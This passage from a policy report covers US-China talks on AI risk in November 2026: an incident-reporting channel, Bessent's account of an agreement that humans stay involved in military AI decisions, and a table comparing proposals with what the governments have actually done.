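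A hotline can also fail when it is needed. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line set up for crises. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call. The AI channel may work better for accidents that embarrass nobody, but those are also the easiest to report without a hotline.

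By 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Shenzhen and the November round

In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

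Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". His remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The second statement is narrower than the first, because most military decisions are not major actions. Both statements cover more than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control".

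The Chinese account is less specific and does not confirm the military agreement that Bessent described. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The 2024 statement had stronger support because both governments published the same sentence. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

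No known report up to 5 December confirms that the officials held their own November round or says that the governments cancelled it. The two sides may have met quietly in Shenzhen or counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. In a Caixin commentary on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

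The table compares the main proposals with what the governments are known to have done.

| Proposal | Supporters | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular technical exchange on a short list of risks | MacCarthy and Schonander | Teams discussed AI in September; a second session is unconfirmed |
| Comparing tests of models before release | MacCarthy and Schonander | Bessent expected it in November; no known exchange |
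| Working group on weapons risks and non-state actors | Kimmel | No known group |
| Renewed talks on nuclear risk | Kimmel's panel | No known talks; Bessent reported a broader understanding on military AI |
| Rules for reporting incidents | Yuyuan Tantian | Channel agreed; no published rules |
| Wider international governance | Yuyuan Tantian | Trump opposed global AI regulation in Shenzhen |
| Looser chip controls in return for a safety pact | Mallaby | The US tightened its controls |

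EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports Trump's opposition to global AI rules. He had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two countries are therefore unlikely to move quickly from sharing information to limiting AI development, whatever China is willing to accept.

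On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI, which is early support for the view that tighter controls need not end contact between the leaders. It is weaker evidence about the working-level talks, because nobody has publicly confirmed that they continued. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute remained unresolved after the meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
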